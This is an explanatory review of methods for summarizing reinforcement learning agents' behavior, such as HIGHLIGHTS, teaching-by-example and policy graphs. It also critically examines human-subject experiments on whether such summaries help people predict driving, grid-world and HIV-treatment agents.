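# Experimental evidence on whether policy summaries help people predict agent behavior and anticipate failures

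## What policy summaries are and how their usefulness is tested

A policy summary is a short selection or description of an AI agent's behavior, meant to show people how the agent acts across the many situations it can face. It may consist of a few video clips, some still images, a diagram or a paragraph of text. Such a summary could help a passenger decide whether to ride in a self-driving car, or an engineer choose between two robots, without hours of watching. Since at least 2017, researchers have tested whether summaries help by showing them to people and then asking questions about the agent that have a right answer.

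### One driving agent, and why nobody can check all of it

A program that drives a car on a highway is an agent, meaning that it repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. The situation at one moment is the state, which here includes the car's lane, speed and heading, and the positions and speeds of the cars around it. The possible actions might be to brake, to move one lane left and to hold speed. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that its designers define. The reward might be small and positive for forward progress, and large and negative for a crash. Most of the agents in these studies are trained with reinforcement learning, in which the program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time.

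Training produces a policy, a rule for choosing an action in every state. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes policies that give one action per state from policies that give a probability for each action. Many agents also learn Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards, usually with later rewards counting for less. For a driving agent, if the car in front brakes suddenly, braking has a high Q-value and holding speed has a low one. On an empty road, the Q-values are close together because a small change of speed or lane has little effect on how the trip ends. Q-values are the agent's estimates, so they can be badly wrong if the agent is poorly trained.

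Nobody can check such a policy state by state. If ten features describe the highway and each can take ten values, there are ten billion states, and checking them at one second each would take more than 300 years. The problem is even larger for real cars. In *Agent Strategy Summarization*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018) note that a car's decisions depend on speed, weather, road conditions and the readings of cameras, radar and laser sensors. They add that even an experienced driver has never thought about many of the possible combinations, such as a child running out after a ball or a tire exploding on the car ahead. Watching recordings doesn't solve the problem, because most of what an agent does is routine and a viewer may well give up before anything interesting happens.

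The 2018 paper by Amir and colleagues defined the research problem of strategy summarization, which is to show people what an agent does in a few carefully selected states before they have to rely on it. Earlier work mostly explained single decisions after the fact. Researchers call explanations of single decisions local and descriptions of the whole policy global. The paper divides a summary system into three parts. One selects the states, one translates the agent's internal representation into terms a person understands, and one is an interface for exploring the result. According to the paper, a good summary is short, covers the states that interest the user, suits the user's purpose and gives some context, such as how often a state comes up. Without that context, a viewer who sees five near-collisions and no ordinary driving may misjudge what an ordinary trip is like.

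### Clips from states where the choice matters

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed a method that several later studies use or compare against. Their idea is to show moments at which a different action would have changed the outcome a great deal. Missing a highway exit costs a long detour, so the decision at the exit is important; choosing between two city turns with similar arrival times is not. They measure the importance of a state *s* by subtracting the lowest Q-value in that state from the highest:

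$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm runs the agent in simulation and computes the importance of the state at every step. Any state can enter the summary while there is room. Once the summary is full, a new state enters only if it is more important than the least important state already there, which it replaces. The algorithm shows each selected state in a clip with the states before and after it, because a single frame shows little. Amir and Amir tested it on the arcade game Ms. Pacman, using 50 simulated games and a summary of five clips, each 40 states long, including ten after the important state. After adding a state, the algorithm skips the next 50 as candidates so that clips do not overlap, which means it can miss a more important state among them.

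Important states often resemble one another, so a summary can include five clips of nearly the same near-collision. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV reduces this repetition by comparing each new state with the most similar state already in the summary and replacing that state only if the new one is more important. Near-collisions are then compared mainly with other near-collisions, so a less important but different scene, such as taking an exit, can stay in the summary. The method needs a measure of how similar two states are. When each state is described by a list of numbers, the Euclidean distance between the lists is sufficient.

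Other researchers measure importance differently. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, subtract the second-highest Q-value from the highest, and credit this version to an earlier paper by Huber and colleagues:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\text{second-highest } Q(s,a)$$

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, subtract the average over all the available actions, where |A| is their number:

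$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a)$$

They call a state critical when this difference exceeds a chosen threshold. The three formulas can pick different clips, even though they look similar. In two invented highway examples, the car ahead brakes hard. The left lane is free in the first example, and a truck occupies it in the second.

| State | Brake | Move left | Hold speed | Best minus worst | Best minus second best | Best minus average |
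|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left lane free | 10 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Left lane blocked | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2.67 |

If the summary has room for only one clip, best minus worst and best minus average both select the free lane, where one of the three actions is a bad mistake. Best minus second best selects the blocked lane, where only one action is any good. Huang and colleagues describe a critical state as one in which a few actions have high Q-values and most are mediocre or low. That description fits the blocked lane better, but their formula, best minus average, ranks the free lane higher because the bad action's value of 2 pulls the average well below the best.

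None of the formulas suits every domain. A highway car can nearly always steer into the barrier, so its worst action is terrible almost everywhere, and best minus worst may fail to separate emergencies from routine driving. Amir and Amir acknowledge that when there are many possible actions, the worst one stops being informative because the agent would never choose it. Best minus second best can instead be too small. Huang and colleagues divide their simulated car's steering into 200 actions, and two neighboring steering angles should have almost the same Q-value even in an emergency, so the gap between the top two would be close to zero. Researchers therefore vary the formula by domain. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) uses best minus worst for a highway agent and best minus second best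 for a Pacman agent, and calls both HIGHLIGHTS. Two studies that both report on "HIGHLIGHTS summaries" may thus have selected their clips by different rules.

When an agent has no Q-values to subtract, the usual fallback is entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions. Low entropy means that the policy strongly prefers a few actions. The 2024 paper *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* uses entropy because its method produces no Q-values.

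More seriously, all these measures depend on what the agent has learned. An agent that has not learned that red lights matter will assign similar Q-values to stopping and driving on, so its summary will not show red lights. Amir and Amir raise this concern about low-quality agents, whose flaws users most need to see. Huang and colleagues try to make use of such omissions, on the theory that an attentive person will notice that red lights are missing.

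### Teaching examples, graphs and text

A different approach starts from the viewer. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, argue that people can anticipate what a car will do in new traffic if they understand what it is trying to achieve. They write the car's reward as a weighted sum of features, such as progress and distance from other cars. A defensive car puts a large weight on distance and an aggressive car puts a small one. Viewers learn nothing about these weights from seeing a car move into an empty right lane, since both kinds of car would do it, but they learn a lot from seeing one speed up and cut in front of another car.

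Their method models the viewer as someone who holds beliefs about the possible weights θ and revises them after each example. It then looks for traffic scenes E₁ to Eₙ in which the car's best behavior ξ would raise the viewer's belief in the true weights θ* as far as possible:

$$\max_{E_{1:n}} P(\theta^*\mid \xi_{E_1},\ldots,\xi_{E_n})$$

The algorithm repeatedly adds the scene that helps most, stopping at ten scenes or when no further scene helps. In a goal-inference reading, the viewer infers the agent's reward from its observed behavior, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. In an imitation-style reading, the viewer recalls what the agent did in similar states without inferring a goal. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, treat it as a key difficulty that nobody knows in advance which reading a given person will use. A set of examples that works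 well for one kind of reader may work badly for the other.

Selecting clips by importance doesn't require assumptions about how people reason. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, chose HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an importance-based method, partly because it makes no such assumptions and takes less computation. However, the selection process doesn't check whether a viewer could learn the policy from the clips. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) takes a teaching approach, which it describes as looking for the smallest set of demonstrations from which a given model of a student can learn.

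Policy graphs show the policy as a diagram instead of a set of individual moments. Saulières describes a version by Topin and Veloso that groups states in which the agent takes the same action for similar reasons, judged by which features matter most. Each group is a node labeled with its action, and arrows between nodes give the probability of moving from one group to the next. For the highway agent, one node might be labeled "slower car ahead, left lane free: move left", with an arrow marked 0.9 to "open road: hold speed". Saulières classifies these graphs as simplified substitutes for a policy rather than as summaries, but readers use them for much the same purpose. They cover far more behavior than five clips can, but they also merge states that may differ in ways a user cares about.

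Written summaries state patterns in an agent's behavior directly. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, object that clip summaries leave viewers to find these patterns themselves from the few demonstrations they have time to watch. Their system records 50 runs of an agent in small grid worlds and uses fixed rules to turn each observation and action into a sentence. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, then summarizes the log. The summary can describe regularities that no single clip contains, such as a habit of turning toward the nearest key. But it can also include plausible descriptions of behavior that never occurred, while a clip always shows something the agent did.

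### What the tests ask people to do

In 2018, Amir and colleagues proposed measuring how well people understand agents by asking them to predict an agent's actions or rank agents by performance. Later work added other tasks, and five tasks cover most of the experiments.

Prediction is the most direct test. The participant studies a summary, sees a new state and says what the agent will do there. Researchers then compare the answer with the action the policy takes. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, like this test because it is easy to score and works in most environments, but they warn that the answer can be easy to guess. They also question how much one action reveals about an agent that takes thousands of actions to reach a goal.

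In an agent selection task, participants see summaries of two agents and pick the better performer. Amir and Amir asked people which Pacman agent should play on their behalf and paid a small bonus for each correct choice, judged by the agents' average scores. The task resembles a real decision but does not require much knowledge of the policy, since one clip of an agent running into a ghost may be enough to choose.

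Other experiments test whether participants can identify the agent's goal, which they may do by describing its strategy in their own words or by picking the goal from a list. For the list, researchers need several agents, each trained on a different reward, so that there is one correct answer and some plausible wrong ones.

In the take-over task, participants act as supervisors who see a state and say whether they would take control from the agent. Huang and colleagues want participants to leave the agent alone if the choice of action hardly matters, or if it matters and the summary shows the agent handling a similar state well. If the choice matters and nothing similar appears among the agent's critical states, they want participants to infer that the agent probably has not learned that the state is dangerous, and to take over. That inference is shaky when the summary is short, because a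 similar state may have been left out for lack of room.

In fault-finding tasks, participants identify where an agent fails or needs more training. The measures in Amir and colleagues' 2019 paper include how well a person can spot an agent's blind spots and how well the two work together after the person has read a summary. Of the five tasks, fault-finding most resembles a safety reviewer's work. It is hard to set up because the researchers must know the faults beforehand.

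Many studies also ask participants to rate their confidence, satisfaction or mental effort. These ratings measure how people feel about a summary, which matters if anyone is to use it. Gyevnar and Towers object when researchers treat them as proof that an explanation works, because the ratings are opinions and a participant can feel well informed but still answer wrongly.

### Better than what?

Experiments test policy summaries by comparing them with a baseline, and the choice of baseline varies widely. Some participants may get no summary. Others get only a performance statistic, as when Huang and colleagues told one group that a policy for the video game Pong wins 95% of the time. A random summary takes clips from arbitrary points in the agent's run, so it mostly shows common situations, and a similar baseline deliberately shows the most frequent states. First clips show the start of a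 run, which is what a person would see if they watched until they ran out of time. A rollout is an unedited recording of the agent acting. The baseline can also be another summary method, as when Amitai and Amir compared HIGHLIGHTS with a new method that shows where two agents disagree.

Comparing a policy summary with no summary shows how much it adds to what people already know, while comparing it with random clips of the same length suggests whether the selection of clips matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who see no summary correctly predict 60% of a car's actions from what they know about driving. A second group sees random clips of uneventful motorway driving, which mislead them, and scores 55%. A third group sees a new summary and scores 62%. The new summary beats the random clips by seven percentage points but no summary by only two, and a study without the no-summary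 group would miss this. Random clips are also a useful comparison because, if a study shows only that a summary beats no summary, any footage of the agent might have helped as much.

Understanding the results also requires a few statistical terms. The chance level is the score expected from guessing: 50% for a choice between two agents and 25% for four equally likely actions. An uninformed person can score higher than this. For example, if a car holds its speed in 90% of the test states, someone who always answers "hold speed" scores 90%. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the summaries made no difference. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. An odds ratio divides the odds of a right answer in one group by the odds in another, so if 80% of one group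 answer correctly (odds of 4 to 1) and 50% of the other do (1 to 1), the odds ratio is 4. Amir and Amir treat odds ratios from 1.5 to 3 as small effects, from 3 to 5 as medium, and above 5 as large.

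## Predicting a car's driving after watching chosen examples

In a 2017 study, Huang and colleagues tested whether people could predict a simulated car's path in new traffic after watching a few examples of its driving. The car always took the path that earned the most reward under one fixed set of reward weights, which made it not especially careful to keep away from other cars. Participants never saw the weights and had to learn the car's driving style from the examples.

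Every scene showed a three-lane highway with the autonomous car in the middle lane and one other car nearby. The researchers built 21,216 scenes by varying the other car's lane, distance and speed, and whether the autonomous car had to merge right or drive on. In three types of scene, the cars get in each other's way, and the autonomous car has two strategies for each type. When it merges into an occupied right lane, it can speed up and go in front of the other car or slow down and go behind it. When the other car is ahead in the same lane, the autonomous car can stay behind or change lanes to pass. When the other car is close behind, the autonomous car can move over or speed up. Most scenes fit none of these types, and the autonomous car reaches its goal without reacting to the other car.

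### Exact and approximate viewers

Which scenes the method chooses depends on how its modeled viewer is supposed to learn. After watching paths ξ₁ to ξₙ, the modeled viewer's belief in a candidate set of weights θ is

$$P(\theta\mid\xi_1,\ldots,\xi_n)\propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(\xi_i\mid\theta)$$

Here P(θ) is the viewer's belief about the weights θ before seeing any examples, and P(ξᵢ | θ) is the probability the viewer assigns to path ξᵢ given that the car has those weights.

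An exact viewer sets P(ξᵢ | θ) to 1 if the path is the best possible one under θ, and to 0 otherwise, so an example permanently rules out any candidate θ that would have produced even a slightly different path. The algorithm chose only one example for this viewer because it found a scene in which every wrong candidate would have produced a slightly different path from the true one, though real people would miss most of those differences.

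An approximate viewer instead measures the distance d between the path on screen and the path that θ would have produced. Huang and colleagues tried two rules for using this distance. Under the first, the viewer keeps θ if d is no larger than a tolerance τ and rejects it otherwise. Under the second, the viewer never rejects a candidate but trusts it less as the distance grows:

$$P(\xi_i\mid\theta)\propto e^{-\lambda d}$$

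As an invented example, suppose the car merges 3 meters in front of another car, and a slightly more cautious car would have left 3.2 meters. The exact viewer rules out the cautious car at once. An approximate viewer with a tolerance of half a meter still considers both possible and needs an example where their driving differs more.

The researchers also tried three definitions of distance. The first is the difference in reward between the two paths. The second, the Euclidean distance, is the gap between the two paths, averaged over time. The third depends only on strategy, so any two merges in front of the other car count as identical. Both rules give the same result for the strategy distance, which leaves five approximate models. Huang and colleagues did not fit τ or λ to data from people. They chose values that made the algorithm show many different examples, because they assumed that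 people learn from several examples rather than just one.

### What 161 people predicted

The researchers recruited 191 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and dropped 30 who failed an attention check. The remaining 161 were in six groups. One group saw the example chosen for the exact viewer, and each of the other five saw the examples chosen for one approximate viewer.

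All participants then took the same test of six new scenes, one for each strategy in the three types of scene where the cars interact. In each scene they saw four possible paths, two per strategy, picked the one that best matched the car's driving style, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Their score for each scene was the confidence rating, made negative if the answer was wrong.

Someone who guesses will pick the right path 25% of the time on average, but their average signed score depends on the confidence they report. It is −2 if they always report a confidence of 4 and −0.5 if they always report 1. A group can therefore improve its score by predicting better or by being less sure of its wrong answers. Huang and colleagues report only the combined score, so it isn't clear how much of any difference came from better predictions.

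The best of the five approximate models used the Euclidean distance and the tolerance rule. People who saw its examples scored higher than those who saw the exact model's single example (p = 0.025). Most of the other approximate models did little better than the exact one. The researchers chose the best model after seeing all five results, which makes a p-value this low more likely to arise by chance. A simple correction is to multiply the p-value by five, which gives about 0.13.

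The best-performing group had also seen more examples than the exact group. Huang and colleagues checked whether this explained the result and found almost no correlation between the number of examples and performance (r = 0.03).

A follow-up made a more important comparison by testing ordinary driving. Its 28 retained participants watched eight randomly chosen scenes, as a passenger might encounter them. To avoid an unusually lucky or unlucky set, the researchers generated 1,000 random sequences and used the one of median informativeness. Examples chosen with the best approximate model of the viewer led to higher scores than the random scenes, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). The example chosen with the exact model appeared to do worse than the random scenes. On this evidence, examples chosen with a good model of the viewer worked better than those chosen with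 a bad one, but choosing examples had no clear advantage over letting people watch the car drive.

### Seeing only one of two strategies

Huang and colleagues found that people tended to predict the car's driving well when they had already seen it use the strategy that the test scene called for. People who had seen only the opposite strategy did worse than those who had seen neither.

Someone whose only merging examples show the car speeding up and cutting in front might conclude that it always cuts in. They would then predict wrongly in a test where the car has the same weights but the other car is placed so that braking and merging behind earns more reward. A viewer who had seen no merging wouldn't have this rule and would have to predict from the car's behavior in other situations. The example of cutting in would therefore make this prediction worse, despite being accurate and informative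 about the weights.

To measure the effect, the researchers counted "helpful" examples for each test scene. If people had seen the right strategy, the count was the number of times they had seen it. Otherwise, it was minus the number of times they had seen the opposite strategy. For example, seeing three merges in front and none behind would count as +3 for a test of merging in front and −3 for a test of merging behind. This count correlated strongly with performance (r = 0.83), but the total number of examples did not.

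The correlation is strong, but the researchers devised the count after noticing the pattern in the same data. Each data point is also a group's average on one test scene, which hides differences between individuals and usually makes correlations look stronger. The researchers report no separate test of the harmful case.

They tested the remedy with two new groups of participants. One group saw examples chosen by a changed algorithm. Once no further example would noticeably raise the modeled viewer's belief in the true weights, this algorithm added examples of any strategy it had not yet shown. The other group saw random scenes that also covered every strategy. The two groups had 53 retained participants in total.

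| Examples shown | Covers every strategy? | Compared with random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for the best approximate viewer | Not necessarily | p = 0.23 |
| Random, one per strategy | Yes | p = 0.159 |
| Chosen for the best approximate viewer, with missing strategies added | Yes | p = 0.049 |

Only the combination reached the usual 0.05 threshold, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for testing several hypotheses. Correcting for the three comparisons in the table would raise its p-value from 0.049 to about 0.15. They also infer that the viewer model is useful, on the grounds that coverage with random examples did not beat the baseline. That doesn't follow, since they report no direct comparison between that group and the combination group, and p-values of 0.049 and 0.159 can come from groups with quite similar scores.

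One of the printed statistics is also wrong. The researchers estimated the overall effect of coverage with an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the spread within them and summarizes the result as a number called F. They report F(1,107) = 1.82 with p = 0.07 and call the effect marginal, but that value of F gives a p-value of about 0.18. A p-value of 0.07 would fit if 1.82 were a t statistic, whose square equals F in a comparison like this one, so the researchers may have mislabeled t as F. Huang's doctoral thesis, *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (2019), which includes the study, repeats both numbers. The effect misses the 0.05 threshold either way, but a p-value of 0.18 would be very weak evidence of an effect.

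Huang also considered why coverage should matter. If people worked out the car's weights and then calculated what it would do, they would not need to see every strategy. Huang therefore also modeled a viewer who remembers examples and expects a path only if it resembles one the car took in the same type of scene. This is close to an imitation-style reading. The goal-inference models' predictions correlated with participants' confidence ratings for each path at 0.34 to 0.40, and the memory model's at 0.40. A hybrid, which predicts a path only if both kinds of reasoning support it, reached between 0.40 and 0.61. Huang developed the hybrid because of the coverage finding in these same experiments, so it still needs to be tested on new people. In the 2019 journal version of the study, Huang and colleagues say that their original models do not fully capture how people extrapolate from examples.

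Another possible weakness is that the viewer may not notice everything the reward depends on. In Huang's simulations, viewers learned much less from the chosen examples when they ignored either acceleration or turning. The results for simulated viewers who ignored acceleration resembled those of the real participants. Huang suggests that people watching a video may have overlooked hard braking they would have felt in a car.

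### Informative examples that people found uninformative

A group at Carnegie Mellon University has continued this work in small grid worlds, where a robot moves one square at a time. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how informative an example is by how many possible reward weights it rules out. If a delivery robot takes two extra steps to avoid mud, the penalty for mud must be at least as large as the penalty for two steps. The example rules out weights with a smaller mud penalty because they would have produced a different path.

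They used the same idea to grade the test questions. A question is easy if many weights lead to the same path, and hard if only a narrow range does. The 162 participants learned about three robots: one delivered packages, one chose between two goals, and one could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for moving. Plain shapes and colors stood in for objects such as mud so that people could not rely on what they already knew. Participants predicted each robot's whole path in six new grids, and an answer counted as correct if the path earned the maximum reward.

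Participants gave optimal answers 89% of the time on easy questions, 68% on medium ones and 36% on hard ones. The easy questions were designed to be answerable with only a rough idea of the weights, so the high score on them doesn't show that the examples worked. The study had no group without examples and none with random examples, so it cannot show how much anyone learned.

In the first of two experiments, 54 people saw two or three examples per robot of low, medium or maximum informativeness. People gave optimal answers 61% of the time after the most informative examples, 65% after the medium ones and 67% after the least informative. These differences were not significant (p = 0.30), but they were the opposite of what the theory predicts. People also rated the most informative examples as the least informative. Lee and colleagues suspect that these examples contained too much to absorb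 at once.

The second experiment showed 108 people five examples per robot and varied the examples' order and appearance. Starting with easy examples and building up to hard ones made no difference overall (p = 0.98). On hard questions, people who saw only highly informative examples gave optimal answers 46% of the time, against 34% for people who had worked up to them (p = 0.05). Removing visual clutter and keeping successive examples similar also helped on hard questions (45% against 31%, p < 0.001), but not on easy or medium ones.

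Lee and colleagues point out that people did best when the test questions resembled the examples, as we would expect if they were imitating what they had seen. But when two coders sorted 47 of the participants' optional comments, each judged more than half to describe reasoning about rewards. The instructions may have encouraged that reasoning by telling participants which features affected the reward. Imitation was more common in comments from the first experiment, where people saw fewer examples, which fits a suggestion by Lage and colleagues (2019) that people imitate more in unfamiliar situations.

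### Examples that contradict what the viewer expects

The 2021 method judged how informative an example was by comparing the robot's path with alternatives that differed by one wrong move. This was a flaw because few people would think of those alternatives. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead compared the robot's path with the one a viewer would expect after the examples so far. For instance, someone who has watched the robot take two extra steps to avoid mud may expect it to take four if necessary. But the robot's penalty is three points for mud and one for each step, so it goes straight through. The viewer learns that the penalty for mud is too small to justify four extra steps.

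The study tested 216 people and analyzed 212 after removing outliers. The comparison group saw examples chosen by the 2021 method. The researchers also varied whether the examples introduced the reward features gradually, for instance mud first and a recharging station later. All four groups saw the same number of examples. The table gives the share of optimal answers.

| How the method chose examples | Features introduced gradually? | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
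|---|---|---|---|---|
| By what the viewer would expect | Yes | 91% | 45% | 68% |
| By what the viewer would expect | No | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| By one wrong move (2021 method) | Yes | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| By one wrong move (2021 method) | No | 91% | 39% | 67% |

Averaged over the two orders, participants did worse with the new method than with the old one on easy questions (83% against 90%, p = 0.002) and better on hard ones (44% against 37%, p = 0.048), with no significant difference overall (p = 0.49). The loss on easy questions comes entirely from the group that saw surprising examples without a gradual introduction, so the results seem to support a narrower claim than the trade-off between easy and hard questions that Lee and colleagues describe. With a gradual introduction, the new method matched the old one on easy questions and was ahead on hard ones, although its overall lead was not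 significant and participants found it took more effort.

### Testing people during the lesson

All these methods fix the examples in advance and cannot detect when a viewer has misunderstood one. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) added questions during the lesson. After a wrong answer, participants saw the correct path, then another example aimed at their mistake, and then more questions until they got one right. The program updated its estimate of each person's beliefs after every example and answer.

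Of 206 people recruited, 204 remained, with 68 in each of three groups. One group saw only preselected examples, chosen much as in the 2022 study. A second group also answered questions and saw corrections but received no extra teaching. The third received the full adaptive lesson. In all three groups, the median number of examples and questions was 11 for the delivery robot and 22 for the harder skateboard robot.

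The researchers scored the final test by regret, the reward of the robot's best path minus the reward of the path the participant entered. Lower regret is better, and a near miss adds less regret than a bad mistake. Average regret was 0.42 with preselected examples, 0.29 with questions and corrections, and 0.24 with the full lesson. The full lesson cut regret by 43% relative to preselected examples (p = 0.027), the clearest benefit in this line of studies.

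Most of that benefit came from the skateboard robot, whose best path depends on how far away the skateboard is and how far the robot then has to travel. Regret for that robot fell from 0.62 to 0.33 (p = 0.014). Based on the averages, regret for the delivery robot fell much less, from about 0.22 to 0.15.

Lee and colleagues credit the improvement to tailoring the lesson to each person, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring. People in the full lesson also practiced the kind of question used in the final test. The middle group had practice and corrections without the tailored examples, and its score did not differ significantly from either of the other groups' scores. Participants didn't notice the benefit, since the three groups gave similar ratings of how well they understood the robot (p = 0.41).

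Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tried two further ideas from classroom teaching. The study used the same prepared lessons for a delivery robot, here called a taxi, and a skateboard robot. One group explained each prediction in writing. Another saw a wrong path, explained the error and then gave the correct path. The comparison group only predicted paths and saw corrections. Narayan tested 39 people right after the lesson and 30 of them again 24 to 36 hours later.

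Neither idea had a significant effect on the number of optimal answers, either immediately (p = 0.53) or after the delay (p = 0.87). The choice of robot made a much larger difference than the teaching method, and regret was lower for the taxi on both tests. Narayan nevertheless suggests that the two new methods help people remember a policy, because those groups' average number of optimal answers rose between the two tests while the comparison group's fell. But the groups' changes did not differ significantly (p = 0.59), and five of the 13 people in the written-explanation group did not return for the second test. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

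The written explanations are more useful as evidence of how people read examples. Narayan classified 25 people by their main kind of reasoning. Fifteen reasoned about rewards and costs, and only two copied earlier examples. The fifteen generally predicted the robot's path better than the others did. But two people who copied examples are too few for a comparison, and people who find the task easy may also find it easier to explain in terms of rewards.

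## Predicting single actions, and how readers generalize from a summary

Most of the methods for choosing examples described so far assume that viewers infer the agent's goal rather than copy what it did in similar states. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, studied what happens when that assumption is wrong, first with simulated readers and then with 147 people, who predicted one action at a time instead of a whole path.

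### Summaries built for two kinds of reader

For Lage and colleagues, the best summary is the one from which a particular kind of reader could best reconstruct the policy:

$$\max_{T}\ \rho(\hat{\pi}(T,M),\pi^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |T|=k$$

Here T is a set of k states, each paired with the agent's action, and M is a model of the reader. π̂(T, M) is the policy this reader would infer from T, π* is the true policy, and ρ measures their similarity. Changing M generally changes which states are chosen.

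The researchers model the imitation-style reader with a Gaussian random field, which treats states as points in a network and gives each pair a weight v that grows with their similarity. For each action a, a state in the summary scores 1 if the agent took that action there and 0 if it didn't. Every other state scores the weighted average of the states around it:

$$f_a(s)=\frac{\sum_{s'\neq s}v(s,s')\,f_a(s')}{\sum_{s'\neq s}v(s,s')}$$

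The reader then predicts the action with the highest score. An algorithm builds a summary for this reader by repeatedly adding the state that leaves the fewest wrong predictions about the remaining states.

The goal-inference reader first infers the reward weights w and then plans with them. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s. Let μ(s, a) count the features it will meet from then on, such as tiles of each color, with later ones counting for less. If the agent is acting as well as it can, a must earn at least as much as any alternative a′:

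$$w^{\top}\left(\mu(s,a)-\mu(s,a')\right)\geq 0$$

Each example rules out the weights that break this condition, as in the grid-world studies at Carnegie Mellon. The algorithm, which Lage and colleagues adapted from Brown and Niekum, looks for a few short sequences of moves that together rule out all the weights that the full policy would. If a goal-inference summary still has room, the algorithm adds random sequences.

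The researchers simulated both readers in three domains. The first was a grid of 81 tiles in five colors, with rewards from −100 to 100 depending on the color. The second was a small Pac-Man maze with one ghost and one food pellet. The third was a simulator of HIV treatment, where the state is six blood measurements and the agent gives either of two drugs, both, or neither.

Simulated readers usually did much better with a summary built for them. The paper's appendix gives their accuracy for the four summaries that the researchers later showed to people:

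| Domain | Summary built for | Imitation reader, all unseen states | Goal-inference reader, all unseen states | Imitation reader, nine test states | Goal-inference reader, nine test states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | Imitation | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| HIV | Goal inference | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Grid | Imitation | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Grid | Goal inference | 0.24 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

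In the grid, a reader with the wrong summary did little better than someone guessing among five actions. In the HIV domain, the wrong summary lowered accuracy over all unseen states by 47 percentage points for the goal-inference reader but only 13 for the imitation reader.

Pac-Man was an exception, because the goal-inference reader did about as well with either summary. *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz et al., 2019) reported earlier simulations in which some Pac-Man and HIV summaries also worked better than others for a reader they weren't designed for. For instance, the imitation reader learned more about Pac-Man from goal-inference summaries made of two-step sequences than from those made of longer ones. A designer who doesn't know the audience could look for summaries that serve both readers tolerably well, though none turned up in the simulations of the grid.

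Wrong predictions don't always make much difference to the reward. The researchers also compared the rewards that the true and reconstructed policies would earn. With one of the HIV summaries built for goal inference, the imitation reader got many actions wrong, but its policy earned a similar reward to the agent's.

### What 147 people predicted

For the human study, Lage and colleagues kept the grid and the HIV simulator and dropped Pac-Man, which people were more likely to have expectations about. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each person one summary from one domain, built for either imitation or goal inference. Each of the four groups had 35 to 39 people.

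The grid summaries marked the agent's moves on 24 of the 81 tiles. The HIV summaries showed 12 states as bar charts, with the agent's treatment above each. The researchers disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the blood measurements. Participants took a quiz on the instructions and made three practice predictions, then predicted the agent's action in nine new states while the summary stayed on screen.

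| Domain | Summary built for | Mean accuracy | Right answers out of nine | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | Imitation | 0.45 | about 4 | 2.25 |
| HIV | Goal inference | 0.33 | about 3 | 2.25 |
| Grid | Imitation | 0.38 | about 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Grid | Goal inference | 0.37 | about 3.3 | 1.8 |

In the HIV task, people who saw the imitation summary answered about one more question out of nine correctly than people who saw the other summary (p < 0.001). In the grid task, scores did not differ significantly between the two summaries (p = 0.24). All four groups did better than guessing on average, but even people with the best-performing summary got more than half of the questions wrong.

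The researchers balanced the correct actions across the test states so that nobody could do well by always giving the same answer. But nine questions don't divide evenly among four treatments, so at least one treatment must be correct three or more times. A participant who happened to pick that treatment every time would match the average of the HIV group with the goal-inference summary.

Lage and colleagues interpret the HIV result as a benefit of matching the summary to the reader, since most people in that domain imitated. That may be right, but the two summaries also differed in variety. The imitation summary showed 12 separate states, while the other showed four sequences of three consecutive states. Consecutive states tend to look alike, so the second group probably had fewer distinct cases to compare with a new patient. Twelve states picked at random would also have offered variety.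 The researchers tested random summaries on simulated readers but not on people, and they had no group without a summary. The study therefore can't show whether either selection method helps people more than a random sample, or how many of the nine answers people would have got right without a summary.

Each group also saw only one summary. The low p-value is good evidence that new participants would do better on these nine questions with this imitation summary than with this goal-inference summary. It is much weaker evidence about other summaries made by the same two methods.

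The nine questions are also a problem because the researchers chose them partly to preserve a pattern: each simulated reader did well with its own summary and badly with the other. In HIV, the questions exaggerated this pattern. With the wrong summary, the simulated imitation reader did 13 percentage points worse across all unseen states, but 34 points worse on the test states. People did 12 points worse on those test states. If their loss shrank in the same proportion across all states, it would be about five points, but this is only a rough guide because people differ from the simulated reader in many ways.

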